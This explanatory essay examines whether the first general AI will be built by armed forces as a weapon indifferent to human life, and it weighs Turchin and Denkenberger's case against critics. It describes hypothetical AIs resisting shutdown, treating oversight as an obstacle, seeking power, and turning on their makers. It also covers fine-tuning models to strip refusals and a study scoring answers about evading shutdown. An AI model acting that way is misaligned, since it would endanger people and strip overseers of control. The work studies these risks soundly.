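# Military AI and the risk that the first general AI is built as a weapon

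## What the worry claims and the terms needed to judge it

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. One long-standing worry is that armed forces will build the first such system to win wars, and that a machine made for that purpose will give no weight to people's property, welfare or lives.

The blogger Greg Fish stated the worry plainly in December 2009, in *so much for the three laws of robotics…*, a post on World of Weird Things. Fish reasoned that software gets funding only if it does a particular job, so the question for AI is who can afford it and what they want it to do. In 2009 the obvious funder was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was involved in IBM's attempts to model the brain. Armies also had a motive, because their sensors were producing more battlefield data than any staff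 could sort. Fish was answering the Singularity Institute, a small research group that hoped to design a "friendly" AI, and could not see who would spend billions on one. Fish expected that the first thinking machines would care little about harming people, and that "assisting in delivering harm as efficiently as possible would actually be their goal".

Fish's argument is weakest on funding. Fish assumed that nobody would pay for an application that does everything, but companies now raise enormous sums for roughly that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more and the data-centre investment that developers have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. Fish also slides from programs that sort sensor data, which armies plainly wanted, to "cognitive machines", a much more ambitious goal.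 But the underlying point, that whoever pays for a system has a large say in what it is for, does not depend on the payer being DARPA.

An older and wilder version comes from the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. James Daugherty, a volunteer for a service that supplied research on conspiracies and ruling classes, asked the list whether anyone really supposed that the first AI would not be a "top secret project of the Imperialist US Government". The line survives in a reply by Stephen de Vries, *Re: Thinking About Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The archive dates that reply to September 2002, probably in error, since the quoted line is dated 4 September 1996 and Daugherty had made a similar argument on the list that August. In that August post, *Re: Politics vs. Extropianism*, Daugherty said that the Pentagon and the CIA would be first with every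 technology because supremacy is their mission and their secret research budgets are huge. That is a reason to suspect they would try to build AI first, but Daugherty offered no evidence of an actual AI project.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that several AIs of similar strength could police one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, replied with two reasons why it matters who builds the first one. He argued that an AI clever enough to improve its own design might do so repeatedly and outpace every rival before anyone noticed a contest. If progress were slower, other AIs would exist, but people would build them using the first one's discoveries, and the group that made the first would have become powerful enough to set the values of the rest. Bostrom then listed what might make the first AI bad, including an accident or a bad group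 that builds it "for military or commercial purposes", and he did not distinguish between those two purposes. Poley (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, added the possibility of a race between several armies and called it a possible nightmare.

### Three claims in one

These statements run together three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false:

- A military project produces the first general AI. A military project here is any AI effort that armed forces or an intelligence service run, commission or take over.
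- The system is weapons-oriented, meaning that its training or its goals aim at defeating an enemy.
- The system disregards people in general, and not only the enemy.

A general AI could be built by a military, be designed as a weapon, or disregard harm to bystanders, and these features need not occur together. A defence ministry might build one to run supply depots and audit contracts, and that system would not be a weapon. A private company might train one to break into hostile networks before any army had asked for it. A system built solely to defeat an enemy might still take great care not to harm bystanders, as some soldiers do.

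The full worry needs all three, so its probability is the probability that a military project comes first, times the probability that such a project produces a weapon, times the probability that such a weapon has general disregard. As an illustration, putting each at one half gives one in eight. The last two probabilities are conditional, which matters because if training for war strongly tends to produce general disregard, the last is close to one and most of the doubt is about the other two. A low product doesn't rule out a similar danger, because even if a civilian company came first, an army could turn a copy of its system into a weapon that disregards everyone.

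### What counts as general, and whether it is already here

Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the batteries of tests that psychologists use on people. A chess program does only one thing, so it doesn't meet any definition of AGI and is usually called narrow AI. A general AI could draft a contract, find the fault in a payroll program and plan a convoy's route, all about as well as a competent person in each job.

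The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper on automated arms production and the risks of technology, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on the disputes over AGI. Hardly anyone noticed, and a group of AI researchers coined the term again a few years later for their own purposes. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has since drifted.

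The drift bears on whether a military project can still come first. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Neither gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Astra's measured performance doesn't settle whether it is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a system must work out for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

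If Brockman is right, the first general AI is a commercial product and the claim about military priority is already false. If general means nearly every task, done dependably, the question is open. People who hold the worry can also move it up a level, to superintelligence: an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A general AI might plan an air campaign as well as a good staff officer does. A superintelligence would plan it better than any staff in history, and would outdo the best cryptographers and diplomats as well. (The word needs care in American documents, since an executive order of September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes, made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI of any kind.)

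### Three routes to a military general AI

Armed forces could build a general AI in their own laboratories, as Daugherty expected, or pay a company to build one. A company could also build one for civilian customers, and armed forces could then adapt it.

The routes differ in who decides what the system learns. In a government laboratory, officers and officials set the goal and choose the training data. Under a contract, the customer writes the requirements, but the company's engineers make most of the detailed choices, and they bring their own methods and scruples. When the army adapts a civilian model, it modifies a system whose character the developer has already largely shaped.

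The usual way to adapt a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Suppose a model trained on a large part of the internet can describe almost any photograph but does poorly on aerial images of vehicles. An army could make it good at these by training it further on thousands of correctly labelled examples. This costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning can also change a model's manner and tendencies. Companies use it to make their models polite and have them refuse certain requests, and a military customer could use it to remove the refusals.

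A civilian AI project can also become a military one if the government takes it over partway through. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that government agencies may seize civilian research once its military value becomes clear, as happened with nuclear physics at the start of the Manhattan Project.

If a military general AI is most likely to be adapted from a civilian one, then the first general AI would be civilian and the weapon would come second, perhaps only weeks later. In Bostrom's fast scenario, a delay of weeks might be decisive, since the first system would already be far ahead, but in his slow scenario the delay would hardly matter.

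### Two kinds of disregard

An AI gives people "no weight" if harm to them doesn't affect which plan it chooses. Suppose it scores each plan as V − wH, where V is the plan's military value, H is the harm to people outside the fight, and w is the weight it puts on that harm. If w is zero, the AI will choose a plan that kills a thousand bystanders over one that kills none if the first has even slightly more military value, and it can do so without hating anyone. The law of war, the international rules on whom and what armed forces may attack, requires commanders to give civilians some weight and forbids an attack when the harm to them would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A lawful military AI would therefore need a w well above zero.

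A military AI could end up with zero concern for others in two ways. In the first, its commanders do not care what happens to foreigners, dissidents, or people living near the target, and the AI does as they wish. In the second, the AI cares about nobody, including its commanders, and obeys them only while their orders suit its own aims. If ordered to stop, the first AI would stop, but the second would do so only if stopping served its aims.

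The property at stake is usually called alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. If a quartermaster tells an AI to cut a depot's fuel bill, an aligned system might find shorter routes for the trucks, while a misaligned one might alter the meter readings. By this definition, the AI that obeys ruthless commanders is perfectly aligned. Whose aims an AI should serve is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues leave it open in their definition, which allows the relevant intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

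The two kinds of disregard call for different remedies. Better training methods do not stop a commander who wants a massacre, and may even help the commander by making the system more dependable. Courts, legislatures and officers who refuse orders can restrain a commander, but they cannot restrain a system that no longer obeys commanders. Such a system endangers humanity mostly through indifference. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could end humanity, describes a highly capable AI that treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival.

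Instrumental convergence is the standard explanation for why an AI might treat oversight as an obstacle even if nobody built it to. It is the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. An AI that aims to win a war and one that aims to eradicate malaria would both do better with more computers and money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Turchin and Denkenberger trace the idea to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work and argue that the same logic leads any sufficiently ambitious AI to arm itself. They also give Bostrom's later list of intermediate goals, which also includes self-improvement, better technology and protecting one's goals from change. The thesis is strongest for open-ended goals, since an AI that only has to translate one letter gains little from a second data centre.

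Instrumental convergence explains how a weapons-oriented AI could come to threaten its own side. But it also predicts much the same trouble from the malaria AI, which weakens the case for singling out armies.

### Why this is not the debate about autonomous weapons

Much public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons. *Potential impact of artificial intelligence on the emerging world order* quotes the United States' definition of these as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition does not require general ability. A munition that circles over a battlefield until it detects a radar and then dives on it qualifies, even though it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract, or resist being switched off.

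A general AI could be weapons-oriented without controlling any weapon. It might run in a headquarters, planning campaigns and writing code for cyberattacks, while people fire all the weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger place autonomous weapons on the lowest level of military AI, below strategic planning, nuclear early warning and the design of new arms, and think these weapons may be the safest part of it. A treaty that banned every autonomous weapon might not cover the headquarters system.

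### The four positions

People who share the worry expect the first general AI to come out of preparation for war, and expect it to treat human interests as Fish's machines would. Others answer that military purpose does not make an AI dangerous, and that it matters more whether its makers train it to be honest or bind it to the same law as people. Some want a government to build general AI first, under public control, because they trust companies or foreign rivals less. Others think armed forces will not build it, and that the danger comes from the ordinary military use of lesser systems. Dubber and Lazar, for instance, argued in 2025 that the most urgent military threat does not require superintelligence. According to the summary of their case in MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, the threat would come from software agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks from start to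 finish and can copy themselves from machine to machine.

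## The case that the first general AI will be built for war and turn against human interests

Turchin and Denkenberger made the fullest case for the worry in their 2018 chapter, and they took one of its main scenarios from *The Investigation* (1959), a novel by the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem. A character in the novel predicts that weapons in the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union will reach a limit, leaving only the brain of the command staff to improve. Since nobody can improve a human brain, the character reasons, each side will build a computer to serve as its headquarters.

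The character compares these computers to chess machines. A machine that looks ten moves ahead always beats one that looks eight or nine ahead, so neither side can stop enlarging its own without falling behind. "The first demand is to increase it", the character says of the brain. A larger computer also needs more information about the country and gains more control over it. It might call for more steel of a certain kind and a loan to pay for it. If parliament stops to debate the loan, the other side may pull ahead, so parliament loses its say. A listener asks whether the Earth will become a chessboard with people as the pawns. The character says yes and concludes that nuclear war would be the lesser evil.

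In this story, people lose control because they are slow and the enemy will not wait, not because anyone builds a machine that hates people. The chess comparison is weaker. A chess machine sees the whole board and the rules never change, whereas many commanders have won wars by breaking what everyone took to be the rules, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out. Lem's character also expected governments to drive the race, but Turchin and Denkenberger concede that private companies drive it. They say this is because most of the planned economies that might have wanted a giant planning computer have gone, and because long periods of disappointment with AI made people doubt that it was useful.

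### Why an ambitious AI would arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger argue from the AI's goals, regardless of who built it. A goal is unbounded if it has no limit in space or time, such as "create as many happy people as possible", as opposed to "translate this letter by Friday". An AI with an unbounded goal will eventually come into conflict with everyone who wants the world to go differently. Its first opponents are its own creators, who can switch it off, followed by states, other teams and other AIs. It also has a reason to prepare for rivals that do not exist yet. It therefore needs the means to defeat all these opponents, and Turchin and Denkenberger call acquiring those means militarisation.

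They use the word broadly, to cover any instrument that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, and any strategy for winning a contest to dominate the world. Erasing a rival laboratory's hard drives or frightening its researchers with late-night phone calls would count. Because an AI could militarise in this sense without missiles, the claim is easier to accept than it sounds.

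Even an AI that values every life equally, including the lives of bystanders, could kill enormous numbers of people. Suppose it believes that its victory would save eight billion people. By its own reckoning, a plan that raises its chance of victory by one percentage point is then worth 80 million lives, so it would accept the plan even if it killed 50 million people. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this AI to defenders of communism who accepted some victims for the sake of billions of happy people later, but millions died and the ideal society never came.

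The danger is greatest while the AI is still fairly weak. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* calls an AI at this stage a "young AI", meaning one that is slightly more capable than people, is already improving itself, and must fight to survive. It has no time to find an elegant plan, so it may settle for a crude one, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple bioweapon.

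How many rivals the first general AI faces depends on how close together the leading projects are. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times over one year, the second AI would follow the first by about eight hours. They admit that most of the teams they have in mind work on narrow AI. With ten serious teams, the same calculation gives a gap of about a month, which might be long enough for the leader to get far ahead.

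### Why the winner would have a military owner

Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be harder for an AI to rebel against its makers early and improve itself in hiding, as AI-risk writers usually imagine, than to improve itself with its owners' help. To escape, a program has to be small, quick and attentive to the outside world, but to improve itself it has to grow and spend a long time examining its own workings. A rebel has to do both at once while its creators hunt for it. An AI whose owners help it has fewer enemies, and someone can restart it if it crashes while rewriting its own code. So among many projects, the ones in which people and AI work together should move fastest.

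They then argue that the helpful owners will probably be armed forces or like-minded people, because an AI gains most from owners who want it to have as much power as possible in the outside world. The AI might still betray its owners, but only after taking over the world with them.

A second argument concerns who would switch such a system on. Most people would hesitate to launch a machine that might take over the world. If many groups could do it and nearly all declined, the one that went ahead would probably be unusually fond of risk and power. Even if alignment succeeded, the AI would share the aims of a very unrepresentative creator and would still be a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that research on controlling AI could make such a launch more likely, since even a reckless person would hold back from launching a machine that nobody knew how to control.

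### How its values would drift towards fighting

Even if the owners had decent aims, the AI might stop pursuing them. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that this could happen partly because success in war is much easier to measure than happiness or justice. A side wins or loses, and meanwhile it can count the resources it controls. An AI that also valued happiness or justice would therefore come under pressure to set those values aside until it had won.

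The other mechanism is habit. An AI solves problems with the tools it has already built and tested. If those are mostly tools of force, it will be better at violence than at negotiation, and will tend to choose violence. They cite arms industries that lobby governments for more military action as an example of a capability that keeps itself in use. They also cite the Soviet Union, which was supposed to improve workers' lives but spent a vast share of its resources on arms and never returned to its original purpose. A militarised AI might likewise go on preparing for war for ever, against its own copies or hypothetical aliens.

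### Two armies with opposite lists of enemies

Military AIs can endanger everyone even if none of them has the goal of killing everyone. In Turchin and Denkenberger's example, the world is divided into two hostile camps, A and non-A, and each camp has an AI with the goal of killing everyone in the other. Each AI protects half of humanity, but their combined goals are equivalent to a single AI's goal of killing everyone.

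The example can include neutral countries. Suppose each AI has a list of people to spare and treats everyone else as an enemy. A person is then safe only if they are on both lists. If the lists have nobody in common, nobody is safe, and people in neutral countries are the worst off because both AIs treat them as enemies.

But this argument depends on defining the enemy as anyone not on the list. Armies normally do the opposite, naming a hostile force and sparing everyone else. If two AIs each target only the other side's fighters, neither targets civilians, even in a fight to the finish. Civilians could still die as collateral damage, which Turchin and Denkenberger also fear, because two AIs at war would probably hide and spread their hardware through populated areas.

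Such a war might also start without anyone choosing it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, rapid computerised trading helped make share prices collapse within minutes. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two military AIs that have monitored each other peacefully for years and then, within minutes or even milliseconds, respond to each other's moves with stronger and stronger cyberattacks.

### Five jobs and how each could go wrong

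Turchin and Denkenberger expect an advanced military AI to do five jobs, and they think each could lead to a global catastrophe even if the system never improved itself.

- It would plan strategy. A program can beat every human at a board game and still make a poor commander, and it might advise its side to strike first now or lose for ever.
- It would control the forces directly, including drones, ships, soldiers and nuclear weapons. A wrong command could spread through all of them.
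- It would run nuclear deterrence, which includes both early warning and a "dead hand" that can retaliate after a devastating attack. Warning systems have raised false alarms before, and people would find it harder to recognise a mistake made by an AI.
- It would design and manufacture weapons, and might do so too well. The nuclear programme of the 1940s led to much more powerful bombs than its founders had planned.
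- It would wage cyberwar. The victim might treat an attack as an act of war, or interference in an election might help a dangerously unstable leader into office. An attack could also rewrite the goals of the enemy's AI, with results that neither side wanted.

Most of these failures would not need a general AI, and several are ordinary malfunctions. A false alarm can start a war even if the warning system has no goals. In a chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also concentrate on more limited systems. They examine drone swarms and nuclear command, and outline six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could add to the danger. This is good evidence that military AI can be catastrophic, but little evidence about whether a military project will produce the first general AI. The strategic planner is the closest to Lem's machine,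 because people might obey it even when it was wrong.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has written on nanotechnology and machine ethics, thought it unlikely but not inconceivable that a badly made AI would cause human extinction. If it ever happened, he expected that some country's armed forces would have put the AI in a doomsday device to deter attack, and that a rival would have refused to believe the threat. Hall was replying to the blogger Alexander Kruel, who emailed experts questions about AI and published their answers between 2011 and 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). *Kruel AI Interviews* (AI Impacts, 2014) gives an abridged version of Hall's reply. Pat Hayes, another AI researcher, put the chance of extinction at zero and called the idea ludicrous.

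Hall's device would kill everyone because its makers had designed it to, in the hope that nobody would ever trigger it. It wouldn't need unbounded goals or a change in its values. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar trap in which several AIs build doomsday weapons with conflicting conditions, so that meeting one weapon's condition sets off another weapon. Hall's remark is weak support for the wider worry because a doomsday device doesn't have to be intelligent and could be a simple trigger connected to enough bombs.

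### Would a military AI want to rule the world?

The argument depends on the AI having unbounded goals, but armies usually have limited ones, such as holding a strait or driving out an invader. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz distinguished wars for limited aims from wars to crush the enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that the two kinds converge, because threatening an opponent's existence is the strongest way to change its will. But such a threat need not be carried out. The Korean War ended in an armistice that left both governments standing. An AI told to hold a strait until a ceasefire would gain little from controlling the rest of the world.

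They also suggest that an AI with no wish to dominate the world would have too little effect to matter. That is hard to believe now that hundreds of millions of people use such systems every week.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that an AI that really tried to maximise one quantity is astronomically unlikely to become able to exterminate humanity. It would have to list every obstacle and every way of removing each one, then compare them all, which is an endless task. Removing one obstacle also tends to create another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but the metal rusts. The conclusion goes too far, because no general lists every possible obstacle before a campaign, and some have conquered a great deal with rough plans. The point about new obstacles is better, since a conqueror makes new enemies as it goes.

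Philosophers have been arguing about a more general question: whether capable agents would seek power whatever their goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that instrumental convergence suggests they would. A simple piece of mathematics supports part of the idea. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent, let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of Π₁, and let V be how well a plan is expected to serve the agent's goals. Then

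sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁,

where "sup" stands for the highest value that the plans can reach or approach. In words, extra options never make the best available plan worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this result and its limits. It holds only if the new options cost nothing and leave the old ones as good as they were. Gathering weapons takes time and may provoke a response. If a neighbouring state sees an AI stockpiling missiles and bombs its data centre, the AI has fewer options than it started with.

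What counts as "more power" is also unclear until we know what the agent wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Suppose that a war can end in ten ways. In one position, the agent can rule out any single ending, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any single ending to 1/4, which leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that wants only to avoid one ending, like a military AI built only to prevent defeat, prefers the first position, because the second would leave a 1/12 chance of that ending. An agent that wants only one particular ending, like a military AI built for conquest, prefers the second position, because it offers a 1/4 chance of that ending instead of 1/9.

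Tarsney still finds some truth in instrumental convergence. Nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for that much power, instrumental convergence predicts much less.

This complicates Turchin and Denkenberger's argument, because their war scenario requires rivals. If one AI is far ahead, it could gain nearly absolute power, but by their own account an AI with advanced enough technology could probably take over without killing anyone. If many AIs advance together, weapons are useful, but no AI has much hope of ruling alone. The argument works best when two AIs are almost equal and the defeat of one would leave the other unopposed, as in Lem's novel. Turchin and Denkenberger expect rivalry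 to settle into two camps, citing Coca-Cola and Pepsi and the two-party systems of Britain and the United States. These comparisons are loose, and Turchin and Denkenberger admit that China was mostly independent even during the Cold War.

Gaining power also need not leave other people worse off. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI able to expand into space might grow faster by cooperating with people, at least at first. That would give people time, but the AI's reason to cooperate would weaken once it no longer needed their factories and launch sites.

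### Wanting power and seizing it

An agent can find power useful and still decline to grab it. Thorstad (2026) compares power to money in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Anyone who argues that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe has to show that many AIs would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

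A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is often taken to support a similar claim. It concerns an agent that moves between situations and collects a reward in each. For most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does better by keeping more options open, and being switched off leaves it with none. Thorstad responds by imagining that, instead of being switched off, the agent can enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless situations where it can count sheep but which it can never leave. Dreamland has plenty of options, so by the same counting most agents would go there and stay. Either this is right and designers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or it is absurd and counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a real AI will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second view.

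Other papers reach similarly modest conclusions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and preserve its desires, but this tendency is much weaker than a settled drive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, but concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

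Thorstad is reassured that modern language models learn a good deal about morality from their training text. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, the model refused and gave sensible reasons. A good answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. Thorstad thinks even an imperfectly trained superintelligence would probably learn that letting itself be shut down is better than disempowering humanity.

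A project to win wars might train its AI quite differently. The philosophical objections are therefore weakest against the system that Turchin and Denkenberger fear most, an AI whose owners deliberately teach it to dominate. But the argument for fearing that system depends very little on instrumental convergence, since the AI seeks power because its owners told it to. The important questions are whether such owners will build the first general AI and whether their training will succeed.

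### Would people who want power get there first?

The claim that owners speed an AI up by helping it is plausible, but it applies to almost any owner. A company that wants to sell software also helps its AI improve, and that AI doesn't have to escape from anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger need to explain why people who want to dominate the world would help more or better than people who want to make money. Their closest attempt is the claim that such owners take more risks. Taking risks can save time, but it can also produce a system that crashes or turns on its makers.

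Their own account of the law and of rival states supports the opposite conclusion. They write that a project openly seeking world power would alarm other governments and might provoke a cyberattack or even a nuclear strike on its laboratories and chip factories. An AI helped by ambitious owners would therefore not have to fight its creator, but it would face several new enemies. The project could work in secret, but secrecy makes it harder to hire people, buy chips and learn from others.

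History only partly supports the claim that the first general AI will be built for war. Turchin and Denkenberger say that armed forces have rarely paid for fundamental research, but that in the 1940s they took over promising work on nuclear physics, rockets and computers and sped it up with money and concentrated effort. If AI follows that pattern, a military project would start late and catch up quickly. It might well build the first AI designed to dominate, but somebody else would probably have already built the first general AI.

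### Arms makers, the Soviet Union and drifting values

An arms industry sustains itself because its shareholders, who want dividends, and its workers, who want to keep their jobs, lobby for the next contract. A skill inside an AI has no such interests, so the comparison holds only if something else in the AI plays the same role. The best candidate is training that repeatedly rewards force until the system prefers it. Researchers can test for this by training models on harmful material and observing how they behave in other situations.

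The Soviet Union is an odd example of a power that never disarms. Its military spending helped ruin its economy, as Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge, but in its last years it agreed to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles, and it broke up without a war against its main rival. Other states have demobilized faster, such as the United States, which sent home most of its army within about two years of the end of the Second World War. States do drift toward militarization, as the two describe, but they can reverse it. An AI might find this harder, since no voters or tired soldiers would be pressing it to stop.

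The argument also contains a tension, because instrumental convergence is supposed to make an AI protect its goals from change, which would make it resist drifting towards war. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, drift is more plausible, but one of the drives that were supposed to make the AI dangerous is weaker.

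*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) bears on the idea that rewarding an AI for measurable success makes it more likely to seek power. The researchers studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model that had been rewarded for answers a computer could check, as in mathematics and programming. They gave 76 test scenarios to 16 versions of the model, saved at successive points in its training, and counted the answers that showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding bad behaviour. The share was 25% before an intermediate stage and the reward-based training that followed, peaked at 46% early in the reward-based training, and fell to 12% by the end.

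Rewarding measurable success therefore did not make this model steadily more inclined to seek power. But solving equations differs from beating an opponent who fights back, and the scores measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do. The two AI judges that scored the answers also disagreed on almost a third of them. Running the same test on a model trained to win war games would give better evidence about Turchin and Denkenberger's fear.

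### Their peaceful alternatives

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could cause a catastrophe, because its owners would probably use it to try to take over the world. They therefore do not conclude that a friendly country should win the race. They list four ways to avoid such a catastrophe, but most are hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

One way to avoid this outcome is a global ban on building general AI. A ban would remove the danger if everyone obeyed it, but somebody would have to detect and stop those who didn't. Another is an "AI nanny", proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This would be a limited superintelligence under international control, unable to improve itself, that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. To do that, it would need power over every laboratory on Earth, so it would count as militarised under the broad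 definition used in this argument. It would differ from other military AIs in who controlled it and in the limits on its growth.

They also consider creating thousands or millions of AIs so that none has an advantage over the others, an idea they associate with OpenAI's founding announcement of 2015. Tarsney's result counts in favour of this, because none of the AIs could gain nearly absolute power. But Turchin and Denkenberger elsewhere expect many AIs to form two armed camps, and they do not explain what would stop these AIs from doing the same. The last proposal is to give AIs goals that they cannot revise or add to, so that they never develop a wish to dominate. This protects people only from the AIs built that way, and a rival who ignored the restriction might gain the advantage.

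## The case that honest training or shared law matters more than military purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small group whose work on "friendly" AI Fish later could not imagine anyone funding. He used "Friendly AI" to mean a mind that starts with moral guidance from its programmers and learns to correct their mistakes as it matures. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that it would be nice to call military development of Friendly AI too dangerous to consider, but that the theory behind Friendly AI did not support this.

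Stephen Reed had argued that a Friendly AI could serve in war, and Yudkowsky agreed. In his view, a researcher who can work on a military project with a clear conscience can build a Friendly AI that advises a battlefield commander or even controls a weapon. The researcher may be wrong about the war but must be honest with the AI. An AI that fought for reasons its teachers sincerely believed can discover the error later, and should then "say 'Oops' and get over it".

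He thought killing might corrupt a human soldier, but he could not see it affecting a Friendly AI. He extended this to a case where a researcher tells the AI that the present war is unjust, but that it should fight anyway to keep the funding, because it will grow up to save more lives than it took. He wrote that only a very alien mind could go along with that without moral aftereffects, and that an AI is alien enough to do so.

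### Lying to an AI and punishing its doubts

Yudkowsky thought that telling the AI something its teachers do not believe would do permanent damage, as would giving bad feedback to the parts of it that correct moral mistakes. If the institute sold small AIs for targeting advertisements, and a customer complained that one refused to target cigarette ads, the institute would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because a machine had seen through its programmers' moral arguments.

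An army whose AI refused to fight a certain war would probably treat the refusal as a fault. Its researchers would overrule the AI and offer it excuses for the war. If it saw through the excuses, they might alter it until it obeyed. The excuses could cripple its ability to notice its own errors, and he was sure that the alterations would destroy it.

He thought the trouble was that armies buy tools and a Friendly AI is a mind. He imagined two copies of one combat AI serving on opposite sides of a war. If the copies could talk to each other, he expected at least one to stop fighting. He relied on an idea from Robin Hanson, that fully rational agents who know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Since the copies would also have the same values, they would have to agree on which side was right. Missile buyers don't have to plan for this, and he wondered whether a DARPA grant could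 allow for it or a general could understand it. If people who knew the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a self-improving AI with weapons funding.

Companies can do the same harm. A firm whose model refuses profitable work also has a reason to train that reluctance away, and Yudkowsky extended the warning to any developers who answer to someone with other priorities. On this account, the danger depends on what the developers' superiors will tolerate, whether or not those superiors are military.

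His argument assumes a kind of AI that nobody has built, one that would listen to its teachers' reasons and might detect when they were rationalising. Developers make today's models by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs match examples or earn rewards, so the trainer's sincerity has an effect only if it shows in the training material. A sincere researcher and a cynic who used the same material would get the same model. The material can do harm, though, since fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model behave badly much more widely. His warning about punishment applies better to today's models. Armies have a reason to train models not to refuse orders, and a model that learns to stop objecting to one kind of order may stop objecting to others.

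Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. The book argues that developers grow such systems without understanding them and cannot choose the aims that result. If so, an AI trained honestly would be hardly safer than one whose trainers lied to it. Yudkowsky still doesn't think that military purpose is the root of the danger, but his reason has changed. In 2002 he thought a conscientious army could in principle build a safe AI, and he now thinks even a conscientious charity could not do so with anything like present methods.

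### Law instead of shared values

Hanson, the economist who suggested that AIs of similar strength could police one another, thinks people worry too much about what machines value. In 2009 he compared the problem to emigration. Someone who had to leave home would look for a country where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and thieves were rare, rather than study surveys of its people's values. By the same reasoning, people should want capable robots that trade and obey the law, and need not care much about the robots' other values.

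Once robots are far more capable than people, the choice is more like deciding where to retire. People would have few skills to sell and would live on what they owned, so they would mainly need robots to respect property. Hanson thought this could work if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In such a rich economy, human savings would buy a comfortable life, though people would not be central to events.

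Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that if a superintelligence valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson wrote that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons for fearing foreigners. He argued that people fear strangers because their distant ancestors could keep the peace only with those who looked and acted like them, but that trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. He added that people also fear richer newcomers will outbid them for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but that this problem is worse when the newcomers share their tastes.

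Hanson agreed that war and theft are worth fearing, but he argued that large societies prevent them mainly by making commitments and monitoring important acts, and depend little on sympathy. He later added that he had not said robots are harmless or that their values make no difference. He advised mixing people and machines so that many alliances include both, and having the same institutions keep the peace within and between the two groups.

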